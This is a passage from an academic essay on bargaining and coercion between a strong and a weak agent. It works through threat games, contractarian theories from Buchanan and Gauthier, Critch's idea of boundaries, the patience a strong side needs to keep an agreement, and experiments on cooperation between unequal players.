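In the running example, S would demand 25 and hold W by force in the meantime, and W would demand 11 and resist. These demands add up to the 36 available, so the two could settle at once. Suppose S demanded 28 instead, leaving W with 8. Whichever side won the standoff would gain 3. S gets 14 in each period of waiting but could have 25 by giving in, so it loses 11 per period. W gets nothing while it resists but could have 8 by giving in, so it loses only 8. Because S loses more by waiting, it is the side under pressure to give way, and it would not benefit from the higher demand.

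Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, add that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in long dealings than in Nash's single round. S may want to fight for one period if that improves its terms in all later ones. But these results assume enforceable contracts, and S and W have nobody to enforce theirs. A contract that S could break next year would be worth less to W than an enforceable one with the same terms.

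The results also apply only if S can control W and negotiate with it at the same time. Sometimes taking over would end the talks for good, perhaps because W's traders would flee. Control is then an alternative to negotiating, and in models where the two sides take turns making offers, such an alternative only guarantees S a minimum, here 22. S already gets 23 from even terms, so the alternative changes nothing, and W can point out that S would lose 1 by walking away. Similarly, in Ray and Vohra (2024), what a group could get by itself limits which settlements are possible, but isn't subtracted from the payoffs as a fall-back is. W gets up to 5.5 more in every period when control only sets a minimum than when it is a fall-back (13 rather than 7.5).

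### What each side can secure alone

Cooperative game theory usually starts from a characteristic function, which assigns to each coalition the total it can secure by itself. The Shapley value uses those totals to set each agent's payoff, which is the amount the agent adds when it joins the agents already present, averaged over every order in which they could all join.

If neither side may interfere with the other, v(S) is 20, v(W) is 10 and the two together have 36. S adds 20 if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, for an average of 23. W adds 10 or 16, for an average of 13. Nash's solution gives the same terms when separation is the fall-back. Setting v(W) at 10 already assumes that S leaves W alone, so it would be circular to use the resulting 13 as evidence that S has a reason to do so.

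John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined v more cautiously, as what a coalition can guarantee itself whatever everyone else does. S can still guarantee 20 by staying at home. W can guarantee only 1, because S might take control, and W could then do no better than submit. S now adds 20 if it joins first and 35 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 27.5. W adds 1 or 16, so its value is 8.5.

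No row of the payoff table contains both guarantees, 20 for S and 1 for W, because S gets 20 only by leaving W alone, and W drops to 1 only if S doesn't leave it alone. The calculation lets S threaten W with control without counting what S would lose if W fought back. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, report that Lloyd Shapley saw this difficulty himself. The characteristic function treats a threat that hurts only its target the same as one that hurts both sides.

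John Harsanyi addressed this in 1963 by replacing the two separate guarantees with one. Each coalition tries to maximize its own payoff minus everyone else's, and the largest difference it can guarantee measures the strength of its threats. With two agents, this is the same as Nash's threat game. S can guarantee a difference of 14, and the value is 25 for S and 11 for W.

Unlike the older calculation, Harsanyi's takes account of how much S would lose by fighting. If fighting a resisting W left S with 10 instead of 14, the guarantees would still be 20 and 1, so the older calculation would still give 27.5 and 8.5. Harsanyi's difference would fall to 10, and the terms would return to 23 and 13. Kohlberg and Neyman make the same point with a small game in which one player can threaten to reduce both players to zero. If carrying out the threat also takes 1 from that player, Harsanyi's value changes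 from 3 each to 2.5 and 3.5, while Shapley's original calculation gives the same result as before.

Kohlberg and Neyman also give the value a firmer basis than Harsanyi did, by showing that it is the only one that meets five conditions. Four closely resemble Shapley's. The new one, on balanced threats, is that every agent's position is worth zero if no group can guarantee itself more than the rest get and all the agents together have nothing to share.

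For more than two agents, they calculate an agent's value by averaging the threat strengths of the groups it belongs to, first within each group size and then across the sizes. Suppose S faces two weak agents like W, each of which makes 10 and adds 6 by trading with S. S alone has a threat strength of 8 against the pair, S with one of them has 30 against the other, and all three together have 52 to share. S's value is the average of 8, 30 and 52, which is 30, and each weak agent gets 11, the same as in two separate bargains. If the weak agents could defend each other so well that threatening the pair gained S nothing, the 8 would become 0. S's value would fall to about 27.3, and each weak agent's would rise to about 12.3.

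Whether Harsanyi's value is the right forecast depends on commitment, as Nash's terms do. In Kohlberg and Neyman's small game, one player can ruin both sides. That player would get only 1 if the two acted separately, because the threat isn't credible, but Harsanyi's value gives the player 3. Kohlberg and Neyman defend this by arguing that negotiating players can't ignore such a threat. That seems too strong for S and W. If W is committed to resist and knows that S can't bind itself, W can safely ignore S's threat to fight.

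A year earlier, Harsanyi had analyzed power in terms of costs. He defined the cost of A's power as what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its strength as what B loses by refusing. If S offers W 7.5 and would otherwise take control, leaving W with 1, the strength of S's power is 6.5. If S has to keep guards ready to make the threat believable, they are part of the cost. When B can also put pressure on A, Harsanyi used a different measure of strength, drawn from bargaining theory. *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations* (Harsanyi, 1962) extended these ideas to larger groups.

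### Coercion before trade

In the running example, S has only one way of controlling W. Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, show that when S has more choice, it rarely does best by taking whatever it likes most and then trading from there. They start from the jungle economy, in which the strong take what they want, and let the two agents trade afterwards. An Edgeworth box is a diagram of all the ways to divide fixed amounts of two goods between two agents. Houba and Luttens split it into divisions that the stronger agent can impose by force and divisions that property rights protect.

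In their example there are 4 units of each good, say grain and cloth, and both agents like to have some of each. S can seize any bundle in which four times the units of grain plus three times the units of cloth is at most 16. If no trade could follow, S would take 2 units of grain and about 2.7 of cloth. This is the plain seizure of the jungle economy, and after it both agents would want to trade.

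What S should seize depends on how well it bargains afterwards. If W can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, S will end up no better off than its seizure made it, so S should take its favourite bundle. After trading, S has about 2.3 units of each good. If S can make the offer instead, it will leave W no better off than the seizure did, so S wants the seizure to leave W as badly off as possible. S therefore takes all 4 units of cloth and only 1 of grain, although it likes this bundle less than its favourite. W is left with 3 units of grain and no cloth, and will give up most of the grain for a little cloth. S finishes with 3.25 units of each good, compared with about 2.35 if it had taken its favourite bundle and made the same kind of offer.

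Houba and Luttens prove that a farsighted S always picks a threat on the edge of what it can seize, between its own favourite division and the one that is worst for W. These are the threats they count as credible. As S's bargaining power grows, the threat moves from S's favourite towards W's worst. Trade starts from plain seizure only when S has no bargaining power, and plain seizure is the final outcome only in special cases, such as when W has nothing left.

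The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose that S, once in control of a submissive W, could destroy the last 1 that W keeps by giving up 0.5 of its own. The fall-backs would then be 21.5 and 0 instead of 22 and 1, so the difference would rise from 21 to 21.5 and S's share from 28.5 to 28.75. S would therefore gain by threatening an act of pure spite. But S would have to convince W that it would carry out the threat, since doing so would leave S worse off. Houba and Luttens avoid this problem because in their model S has already done its damage when the talks begin.

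Force also limits what the two can agree on. They settle only on divisions that property rights protect, because both know that S could seize goods again if an agreement left them within its reach. This can favour S even when W's goods are safe at the start, because W has to avoid trades that would expose them to seizure.

### Threatening to stop trading

A stronger agent may threaten to cut off trade instead of sending soldiers. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, models a country whose rival threatens a trade crisis unless it gets a concession. Each government would lose something in the crisis, through shortages at home and lost sales abroad. By Nash's rule, the concession is

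x = ½ × (the defender's loss − the rival's loss).

If the defender would lose 10 in a crisis and the rival would lose 4, the defender concedes 3. If the defender would lose no more than the rival, the rival can't extract anything and doesn't try. A country can therefore protect itself by making the rival depend on it, as well as by depending less on the rival. Even importing from the rival can make the defender more secure, if the rival's exporters would suffer badly from losing the market.

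Kranz also includes a norm against giving in, under which the defender's public tolerates a certain drop in supplies before it pressures the government. Suppose that normal supplies are 40, that the crisis would cut them to 30, and that the public tolerates a 10 percent drop. The defender's loss then counts as 6 instead of 10, and the concession falls from 3 to 1. With a tolerance of 15 percent, the concession would be zero. In the model, a stronger norm can replace some domestic production or some secure foreign supply. But Kranz assumes that a crisis follows if bargaining fails, without asking whether the rival would really start one that also hurts itself.

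The formula agrees with the earlier tables if losses are measured from trade on even terms. If S took control and W submitted, W would lose 12 and S would lose 1, so W concedes 5.5. If W resisted control, W would lose 13 and S would lose 9, so W concedes 2. If S merely stopped trading, each would lose 3, so W concedes nothing. S makes twice as much as W, but as long as the two gain equally from trade, that wealth gives S no leverage unless S can also use force.

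## Deciding whether threats should set the terms

When control is the fall-back, W pays S 5.5 each period to be left alone. Nash's model predicts that payment but doesn't settle whether W owes it or would keep paying it. The economist James Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, starts the bargaining from what each side could hold by force. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, excludes from the starting point whatever a side gained by making the other worse off. Both try to derive rules of conduct from a bargain among self-interested people, so neither can simply appeal to fairness. Buchanan's starting point gives S and W fall-backs of 22 and 1, while Gauthier's gives them 20 and 10.

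### Starting from what each side can hold

Buchanan imagines two people who live on bananas. At first neither takes anything from the other. A spends six units of effort and gets ten bananas, and B spends five and gets twelve. But each could do better by stealing, so both move some effort from gathering to stealing and guarding, until neither would gain from a further change. Buchanan, following Winston Bush, calls the result the natural distribution. Neither person owns anything or has agreed to anything yet, but both know roughly what they will have if nothing changes, and that gives them a basis for a deal.

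The first deal is a disarmament agreement, in which both steal and guard less, which leaves them more time for bananas. Neither has to admit that the other has a right to anything. The agreement doesn't enforce itself, as Buchanan shows with another set of payoffs. A gets 19 and B gets 7 if both respect it, compared with 9 and 2 if neither does. But either could get more by being the only one to break it, 22 for A or 11 for B.

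Buchanan allows for the two to be unequal. One strong enough to kill the other might prefer to let the weaker work and then take nearly everything. The disarmament agreement could then resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weaker produces for the stronger and keeps a little more than bare subsistence. Both sides gain compared with the natural distribution, which is all Buchanan requires of a contract.

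Buchanan argues that the rule that each person keeps what they produce, as in John Locke's account of property, has no special standing before there is a contract. He argues that anyone who does better under the natural distribution will reject the rule unless the other side offers something more. In his illustration, the person who must be compensated is the less productive one, who lives partly by stealing from the more productive one. So starting from force favours whoever would lose most if the taking stopped, and that isn't always the rich.

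Without trade, S is in the position of Buchanan's thief, because it gets 22 from control and only 20 if each side keeps what it makes. W would have to give S at least 2 to make up the difference. Ending control raises the total from 23 to 30, and an equal split of that gain would leave S with 25.5 and W with 4.5. With trade, S gets 23 on even terms, so a plain rule against taking would make both sides better off than control does. Buchanan thinks such a rule can attract negotiators when both gain by it, because everyone can recognise it and it saves a lot of haggling. W could therefore argue for even terms without mentioning fairness. But S gains only 1 over control from even terms, and it could gain 6.5 by holding out for the terms in Nash's threat model.

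*Exchanges with and without the sword* (Meadowcroft, 2023) stresses that Buchanan meant to explain slavery, not approve of it. Buchanan thought slavery obviously unfair, but he also thought that reform should have the consent of everyone whose rights it changes, and a slave contract gives rights to the owners. Meadowcroft concludes that on this view abolition would need the owners' consent. Britain paid its slaveowners when it abolished slavery in its territories in 1833. The payment may have avoided a war, but it also rewarded the people who had done the wrong. If abolition had required the owners' consent, they could have kept slavery going indefinitely by refusing every offer. Under the same rule, a W that had once agreed to pay 5.5 could stop only if S consented, and S would have no reason to consent for less than the payment was worth.

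### Leaving out gains from harm

Gauthier rejects Buchanan's starting point, and also Harsanyi's, which builds in each side's best threat. He replaces them with a condition he calls the proviso, adapted from Locke by way of Robert Nozick. Its main formulation, quoted in *Right constraints* (Lehning 1990), forbids bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. S worsens W's situation if it leaves W worse off than W would have been in S's absence. Failing to help W doesn't count as worsening its situation, and S may worsen W's situation if S must do so to avoid a loss to itself.

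If S were absent, W would make 10. Control raises S from 20 to 22 but cuts W to 1, so the proviso rules it out as a fall-back because it leaves W worse off than S's absence would. S may still threaten to refuse to trade, since that leaves W with its 10. The fall-backs are then 20 for S and 10 for W, and trade adds 6.

Gauthier also has his own rule for sharing the gain. Each side begins by claiming as much as it could get without leaving the other below its fall-back. A side's concession is the fraction of its claimed gain over its own fall-back that it gives up, and the two settle where the larger concession is as small as possible. S claims 26 and W claims 16, each 6 above its fall-back. At 23 and 13, each gives up 3 of that 6, or one-half, and any other division would make one side give up more than half. Nash's rule gives the same terms, so in this example Gauthier and Buchanan disagree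 only about the fall-back.

### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier also argues that terms based on coercion are unstable. He imagines masters and slaves who try to bargain their way out of the waste that slavery involves. Meadowcroft summarises the outcome, in which the slaves walk away once the masters remove the chains and dismiss the guards. The argument can be laid out in steps:

1. The masters hold the slaves by force. The masters have to pay for guards, and the slaves suffer injuries.
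2. Both groups would gain if the masters dismissed the guards and the slaves went on serving of their own accord.
3. They agree to this, and the guards leave.
4. The slaves compare serving with leaving. They agreed to serve in order to be rid of the guards, but the guards have now gone.
5. The slaves therefore leave, unless serving is worth their while for some other reason, such as good wages.

The slaves served only to keep the masters from using force again, and would stop once they no longer feared it. The masters had mistaken this service for a benefit of cooperation.

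Suppose that W has agreed to take 7.5 out of fear of control, and that S then loses the ability to control it. Even terms would give W 13, so W is giving up 5.5. It could make 10 on its own, so it would now rather end all dealings than keep taking 7.5. To keep the trade, it would give up at most 3. Fear of control is the only reason to give up the other 2.5. Even the 3 is doubtful, because S would also lose by ending the trade.

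The result would be less extreme if both sides had bound themselves to fight. W would then give up only 2 and keep 11, which is still better than being alone. It wouldn't leave once the danger had passed, though it would probably ask for new terms.

### When the stronger side can come back

The argument depends on the guards being gone for good. The former slaves would have kept serving if the guards had been waiting nearby. Similarly, suppose S withdraws its soldiers to its own side of the border and keeps them there. If W stops paying, S can retake control for a period. That gives S 22, which is 1 less than it would get from trade on even terms. But if the period of control persuades W to start paying again, S gains 5.5 in each later period, so it recovers its loss in the first of them unless it cares very little about the future. W can work this out too, so it keeps paying.

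If S had instead disbanded its army and raising another would cost 20, S would need four periods of renewed payments to come out ahead, and W could build defences before the new army arrived. Gauthier's argument therefore applies if S has given up the means of control, but it has little force if S has only promised not to use them.

Buchanan replied to Gauthier in 1988. According to Meadowcroft, he argued that the slave contract permanently preserves the advantage the master already had. Buchanan said that a slave who couldn't survive independently has no feasible alternative to compare with slavery, so we can't call the contract coercive, even if the master's presence is what makes independence infeasible. This is a perverse test of coercion, because S's rule would count as less coercive the more thoroughly S destroyed W's alternatives. It is still reasonable as a forecast, since an alternative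 that S will never allow doesn't help W in a negotiation.

*Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), which shares the contractarian view that morality rests on agreement, takes a position close to Buchanan's. It holds that the correct baseline is what would happen if the parties failed to agree, whereas Gauthier uses what would have happened if they had never met. If S would take control whenever talks failed, W's baseline is 10 on Gauthier's view and 1 on this one.

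Gauthier accepts that the proviso may not hold between peoples with unequal technology, because a people with better technology can often violate it and still get the weaker people to go along. His case for the proviso assumes that the parties are equally rational. He regards technology as in a sense part of rationality because it helps people achieve their ends, so a large gap in technology undermines the assumption. This is a big concession, since a gap in technology is one of the most common reasons one agent can control another.

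In such cases, Gauthier distinguishes complying with an agreement from acquiescing in it. If insisting on the proviso would leave the stronger side no reason to make a deal, the weaker side should acquiesce in worse terms. In the running example, W can still insist on the proviso, because S gets 23 from even terms and only 22 from control. If controlling W reduced S's payoff by 1 instead of 3, S would get 24 from control, and W would have to offer S at least 1 more than even terms to make a deal worthwhile.

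### Why a selfish agent would accept the proviso

Gauthier needs a reason for S to accept the proviso even if S cares nothing for W, so he appeals to what he calls constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer keeps to a fair joint plan even when it could gain by breaking it, provided it expects the others to keep to it too. Gauthier argues that agents benefit from this disposition because people can usually tell who has it and won't cooperate with those who don't. He adds that a rational agent will comply only with terms that are close to fair, which he calls narrow compliance. If so, nobody would deal with an S that insisted on terms based on threats.

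W might bind itself to refuse anything below 13, but S might also bind itself to refuse anything below 28.5. Gauthier argues that S wouldn't carry out a threat that hurt S itself. Yet his theory relies on agents that can bind themselves to keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, and such agents could presumably bind themselves to carry out threats too. His better argument is that carrying out threats hurts both sides, so both might do well to give them up in advance. That would appeal to S if it expected many negotiations to fail, but if its threats always worked, giving them up would lose it 5.5 in every period.

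Whether W gains by refusing an unfair offer depends on what it expects S to do next. Suppose W turns down an offer of 7.5, and S then either takes control or settles for even terms. W gets 1 in the first case and 13 in the second, so it does better by refusing only if it puts the chance of control below about 46 percent. If S would go home instead of settling, W must put that chance below about 28 percent. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in Gauthier's account of narrow compliance, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, proposes an amended definition to solve it, but under any definition W would still have to guess how S will respond.

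The reason to keep a real agreement also may not extend to an imagined one. If S makes a promise and W believes it, S gets a trade it wouldn't otherwise have had, which is a reason for S to be the kind of agent that keeps promises. But Gauthier's bargain between S and W is hypothetical. S would have made many different promises in other hypothetical negotiations, so it needs a reason to honour the ones from this negotiation in particular. Other agents might check whether S is disposed to honour them and reward it if so, but S's being rational doesn't guarantee that they will.

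The proviso also restrains only agents that want to cooperate. In the version of the example based on Hume's creatures, S gets 29 from control and 23 from trade on even terms, so constrained maximization gives S no reason to give up control.

### The moral premise in the proviso

Lehning argues that Gauthier put a moral premise into the proviso and derived the rest of the theory from it. Gauthier acknowledges that rights are the starting point of agreement, not its outcome. Lehning finds this odd in a theory called morals by agreement, and suggests that people should first have had to agree on what each may bring to the bargain. He also notes that Gauthier lets people bring unequal talents to the bargain but treats them all as equally skilled bargainers, which looks like an ad hoc way of keeping the procedure fair.

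The criticism seems right. A purely selfish S has no reason to care what W would have had without S, so the proviso can't come from self-interest alone. Someone who already thinks that S shouldn't profit from harming W may find the proviso a good statement of that belief, but even they might not accept Gauthier's terms. John Rawls agrees that people shouldn't get more because they can make better threats, but he also thinks that nobody deserves their natural talents. He would ask whether S makes 20 and W makes 10 only because S was luckier, and he might prefer a split that favours W more than 23 and 13.

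Comparing how each side fares with how it would fare if the other didn't exist can also lead to strange results. Suppose W's boats fish in waters that S would otherwise have to itself, and the two don't trade. S would make 24 if W didn't exist, but it makes 20 if it leaves W alone and 22 if it controls W. By controlling W, S is only reducing a loss that W's presence causes, so the proviso seems to allow it, although control takes W from 10 to 1 and gains S only 2.

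### Protecting the fall-back

Meadowcroft would repair Buchanan's theory by adding a right of exit, an idea he takes from Chandran Kukathas and Nozick. Anyone could leave an arrangement they found intolerable, which would separate real exchanges from those that one side maintains by force. With this right, W could always go back to making 10, so S could never demand more than 3 above even terms. But this works only if W has somewhere to go that S can't or won't reach.

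Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, makes this the central issue. A fall-back is stable only if something protects it from what happens in the negotiation. People who can't agree on a price can usually go home, and this is a definite fall-back because walls, laws and habits keep the other party out. Critch calls such protections boundaries, meaning layers that separate a living system from its surroundings, such as cell membranes, skin, the fence around a family's yard, firewalls and national borders. Whether a boundary exists isn't purely a matter of opinion. Critch is mainly concerned with AI, and thinks that whether it causes human extinction depends a good deal on whether the boundaries around people's bodies, minds, territory and computer systems hold.

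To find the fall-back in a particular case, Critch asks three questions, moving to the next only if the answer is no:

1. Does a strong physical boundary already separate the agents? If there is a sea between S and W that S can't cross, W can simply stay at home.
2. If not, does an existing social convention protect the boundary? W may have an open border that armies in the region don't cross.
3. If not, would the agents have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which of them they would be? Critch suggests that they might then already share a convention without ever having discussed it, an idea that Critch has also applied to civilizations that never meet.

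An observer could check the answers to only the first two questions. For the third, suppose that an agent has an equal chance of being S or W, and that the payoffs of the two can be compared. Trade is worth 18 on average, both on even terms and on the terms that S could get by threatening control, because the threat changes only who gets what. The agent would prefer boundaries if it disliked risk, since an equal chance of 23 or 13 is safer than an equal chance of 28.5 or 7.5. It would also prefer them if talks sometimes failed. If one negotiation in ten broke down, the average would be 17.7 with boundaries and 17.35 without. That is a small reason to respect boundaries, and S already knows which agent it is, so it does not face the uncertainty that this comparison assumes.

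The ecologist and physicist already accept that living things have boundaries, and Jan Kulveit makes a related complaint in a comment on Critch's essay. Critch had written that most formal accounts of rational agents leave out boundaries. Kulveit replies that Critch is ignoring a lot of research, including work by Karl Friston and others and the field of autopoiesis, which studies how living systems produce and maintain themselves. Critch accepts the references but says the claim was about economics and game theory, where these ideas haven't caught on. Kulveit had already granted that they are less common there.

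Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, suggests that there may be a series of fallbacks. The agents first bargain in a way that respects their boundaries. If that fails, the conflict escalates and they bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and so on, perhaps until they can no longer judge how good or bad an outcome would be. W's first boundary is its border, and while that holds, W can expect 13. If S can cross the border and W would submit, W gets 7.5. If S can also make the spiteful threat to destroy the last 1 that W keeps, W gets 7.25. Nearly all of W's loss comes when the border fails, so W should put most of its effort into holding it.

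Critch labels the proposal "research ideas", and nobody has shown that rational agents must take boundaries as their fall-back. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, an informal follow-up, argues by analogy with poker. Players can leave a table that tolerates deceptive tricks and join another, so the honest tables should prevail. This argument works for players who can leave, but a weak state can't move away from a strong neighbour.

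A boundary that S can cross cheaply also protects very little. Suppose that W has a wall, and that controlling W from the other side of it would cost S an extra k in every period. S's fall-back drops to 22 − k, and by Nash's rule W pays

½ × (11 − k)

for as long as S's threat is believable. If S can't bind itself, that stops being true when k passes 2, because S would then rather go home than take control.

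| Extra cost to S of crossing the wall | W pays if S can't bind itself | W pays if S can bind itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

If S can't bind itself, a wall that adds 3 to the cost of control is worth 5.5 to W in every period, so W should be willing to spend almost that much on it. A wall that adds only 1 saves W 0.5, so if W can't afford a higher one, it may do better not to build.

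## Checking whether the stronger agent will keep the agreement

All the terms so far assume that S will keep the agreement. But S could still get 30 in a single period through a surprise seizure. A wall or a better bargain may reduce that temptation without removing it. With no outside enforcer, S will keep the agreement only if a breach would make later periods worse for S and S gives those periods enough weight.

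### How patient S has to be

Let C be what S gets in each period while the agreement holds, D what it gets in the period when it seizes, and P what it gets in each period after that. With δ as S's patience, a payoff one period away counts δ times as much as one today, and a payoff two periods away counts δ² times as much. Suppose that W never trusts S again after a breach. Keeping the agreement is then worth

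C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ),

and seizing is worth

D + δP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good for S when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

In the running example, D is 30. The other two figures depend on the agreement's terms and on what W can do after a breach.

| Terms | After a breach | C | P | Patience S needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even terms | W can't resist, so S controls it | 23 | 22 | 0.875 |
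| Even terms | W would resist, so S goes home | 23 | 20 | 0.7 |
| W pays S 5.5 | W can't resist, so S controls it | 28.5 | 22 | 0.1875 |
| Even terms with Hume's creatures | S controls W at no cost | 23 | 29 | No patience is enough |

In the first row, S gains 7 by seizing and then loses only 1 in each later period, so it will keep the agreement only if it cares a great deal about the distant future. If W can credibly resist, S loses 3 in each later period instead, so a less patient S will also keep the agreement. In the last row, S loses nothing later, and the fraction is 7, which δ can't reach because it can't exceed 1.

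The third row gives W a reason not to hold out for even terms. When W pays S for its power, S has little left to gain by seizing control, so nearly any S will keep the agreement. But W must also be patient enough to keep paying. If W withholds the 5.5 for one period, it has 13 for that period, but S then takes control for good, which leaves W with 1. By the same formula, W needs a patience of 5.5/12, or about 0.46. If the two are equally patient, the easiest terms to keep are 27.2 for S and 8.8 for W, which both will respect at any patience above 0.35.

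W can also lower D. S makes 20 by itself, so if W never leaves more than 5 within S's reach, a seizure brings S to 25 and the 0.875 in the first row falls to 0.67. If W never leaves more than 3 within reach, seizing gives S no more than trading does, so S has no reason to seize even if it cares nothing for the future. W therefore has good reason to make frequent small deliveries, provided it can store the rest somewhere safe.

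Patience here isn't only a matter of temperament. If S gives next year a weight of 0.95 but sees a one in ten chance that its dealings with W will end before then, the effective δ is 0.855, and even terms with a W that can't resist will fail. The length of a period matters too, because it is the time S can enjoy a breach before W responds. If W took 25 years to respond, the same S would give the next period a weight of only about 0.28. (How quickly W can detect a hidden breach depends on what it may inspect, which comes up later.)

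### Why S may want W to be able to hit back

Ertürk (2010), in *Asymmetric Power and the Commitment Problem of the Powerful*, argues that W's ability to resist seizure by S often helps both of them. A shopkeeper who raises the price of umbrellas during a rainstorm makes a windfall that day but loses customers for years. Fear of a backlash would have protected the shopkeeper's long-term interest. Ertürk also cites the economic historian Avner Greif's example of a medieval ruler who wants to attract foreign merchants. Once trade is flourishing, the ruler can rob them one at a time. If the merchants can credibly threaten to boycott the ruler together, robbing them is unprofitable, so they are willing to come.

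The running example supports this for an S of middling patience, such as δ = 0.8, which lies between the first two thresholds in the table. If W can't resist, S would break an agreement on even terms. W can foresee this, so the agreement never starts. S then relies on control, which gives it 22 in every period, worth 110 in all. If W can resist, S will keep the agreement, W will risk trading, and S gets 23 in every period, worth 115. So S is better off when W can resist. This isn't true of every S. An S with δ = 0.9 would keep the agreement even if W couldn't resist, and one with δ = 0.5 wouldn't keep it in either case.

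Competition among strong agents can make them less likely to keep an agreement. Ertürk describes airport cab drivers who overcharge tourists even though they know this hurts the reputation of all the local drivers. An honest driver bears the whole loss from charging less but gets only a small part of the benefit to that shared reputation. If W faces several agents like S and can't tell them apart, each of them has a similar excuse for breaking its agreement.

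Repetition alone doesn't protect W either. *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure* (Ertürk 2016) describes a stronger trader that can push costs onto a weaker one in every round, which the weaker one tolerates as long as leaving would be worse. The stronger trader cooperates only if it gains more from cooperating than from shifting those costs. Past some level of inequality it prefers to exploit, and the total the two produce falls. A weaker trader with decent alternatives limits the exploitation because it will leave sooner or become harder to deal with. In the running example, W has no such alternative once it is controlled.

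### What the folk theorem leaves open

Game theorists call the general result behind this reasoning the folk theorem. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did.

S can guarantee itself 20 and W can guarantee itself 1. If both are patient enough, they could sustain almost any split of the 36 from trade that gives S between 20 and 35 and W the rest. They could also sustain permanent control, since each side is already doing its best given what the other does. Wang and colleagues note that contributing nothing is likewise an equilibrium in most of the games they study. The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible between a patient S and W, but it isn't evidence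 that a powerful agent will choose restraint over control, or equal terms over harsh ones. Which outcome they reach depends on something else, such as their history or a division that both find obvious.

### Experiments on unequal players

Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) derived the same patience condition in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, for a game in which unequal players contribute to a common pot. Each player receives an income every round and decides how much of it to contribute. The experimenter multiplies each contribution by that player's productivity and divides the result equally among the players. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, a contribution of 1 returns 0.8 to each of them, so the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8.

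Suppose the richer player has an income of 3 and the poorer has 1. If both contribute everything, each gets 3.2 a round. If the richer player holds back its contribution, it gets 3.8 that round, but only its own income of 3 in each round after cooperation ends. It gains 0.6 once and loses 0.2 in each later round, so it has reason to keep cooperating only if it values each round at least 0.75 times as much as the one before. With equal incomes, the threshold would be only 0.25. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation always becomes impossible once one player has a large enough share of the income, because the other has too little to withhold.

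An experiment tested the theory with 436 people recruited online, who played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. After that, there was a 50% chance of another round each time. Some pairs had unequal incomes, some had unequal productivities, and some had both. Pairs gained most overall when the richer player was also the more productive one. When the poorer player was more productive, the richer player often gave only as much as the poorer one, which was a much smaller share of the richer player's income.

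Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 550 students in Beijing and found the same ranking. The table below covers pairs in which one player had three times the other's income. The patience figures follow from the productivities Hauser and colleagues used, and the last column comes from the Beijing experiment.

| More productive player | Patience needed for full cooperation | Rounds in which both gave everything |
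|---|---|---|
| The richer one | 0.23 | 43.5% |
| Neither | 0.75 | 26.1% |
| The poorer one | More than 1 | 18.3% |

How far a player's patience exceeds the threshold seems to matter. Players who expect at least 20 rounds should have more than enough patience to cooperate in both of the first two rows, yet they cooperated fully much less often in the second. An S whose patience only narrowly exceeds the threshold may therefore break an agreement, so W would be wise to want a wide margin.

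Unequal players may also fail to agree on what a fair contribution is. When Wang and colleagues changed the game so that the pair only had to reach a fixed target, unequal incomes lowered the total gain regardless of which player was more productive. They suggest that richer players may prefer both to give the same amount, while poorer players prefer both to give the same proportion. Sometimes the weaker side is the one that breaks an agreement. In *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud, 2007), fixed pairs played 40 rounds of a game in which each player is tempted to cheat. Unequal payoffs reduced cooperation, and the players with the lower payoffs were more likely to cheat after a round in which both had cooperated. An S that has negotiated its way to 28.5 may face the same risk.

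These players differed in wealth. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) instead varied the power to punish. In the experiment, 120 people played 50 rounds in pairs. Each player gained 1 unit if both cooperated and nothing if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat gained 3 units and the other lost 2. After each round, either player could spend 1 unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took 1 unit from its target, and a strong player's took 4. The table gives the proportion of rounds in which players cooperated, excluding rounds that either player sat out.

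| | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 70% | 77% |
| Strong players | 78% | 84% |

Both types cooperated somewhat more when the partner could hurt them, as the theory suggests, but actually being punished didn't make cheats more cooperative. Weak players who had cheated a cooperative partner later cooperated 35 percent of the time if the partner punished them and 43 percent if it didn't, which is not a reliable difference. When both players were strong, punishment cut the figure from 71 percent to 22 percent. Cheats were far more likely to start cooperating if the partner had cooperated (48 percent) than if it had cheated too (10 percent). Some players also retaliated against strong punishers, but none did so against weak ones.

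Punishment by strong players may have failed to increase cooperation in the earlier experiment because players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so punishment couldn't make them cooperate slightly more. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, let another 120 people choose how much to cooperate and raised the strong player's punishment to 6 units. Punishment by strong players still didn't increase cooperation.

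Larger groups may be different. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) found that groups with one strong punisher and three weak ones cooperated as much as groups of equals with the same average power to punish. The strong players contributed about as much as the weak ones, punished more and earned more. They might have been expected to exploit their position, because the others posed less of a threat to them than equals would have, although Robert Axelrod had suggested that a few powerful actors could establish a norm by their punishments alone. However, players never learned who had punished them, so nobody could retaliate.

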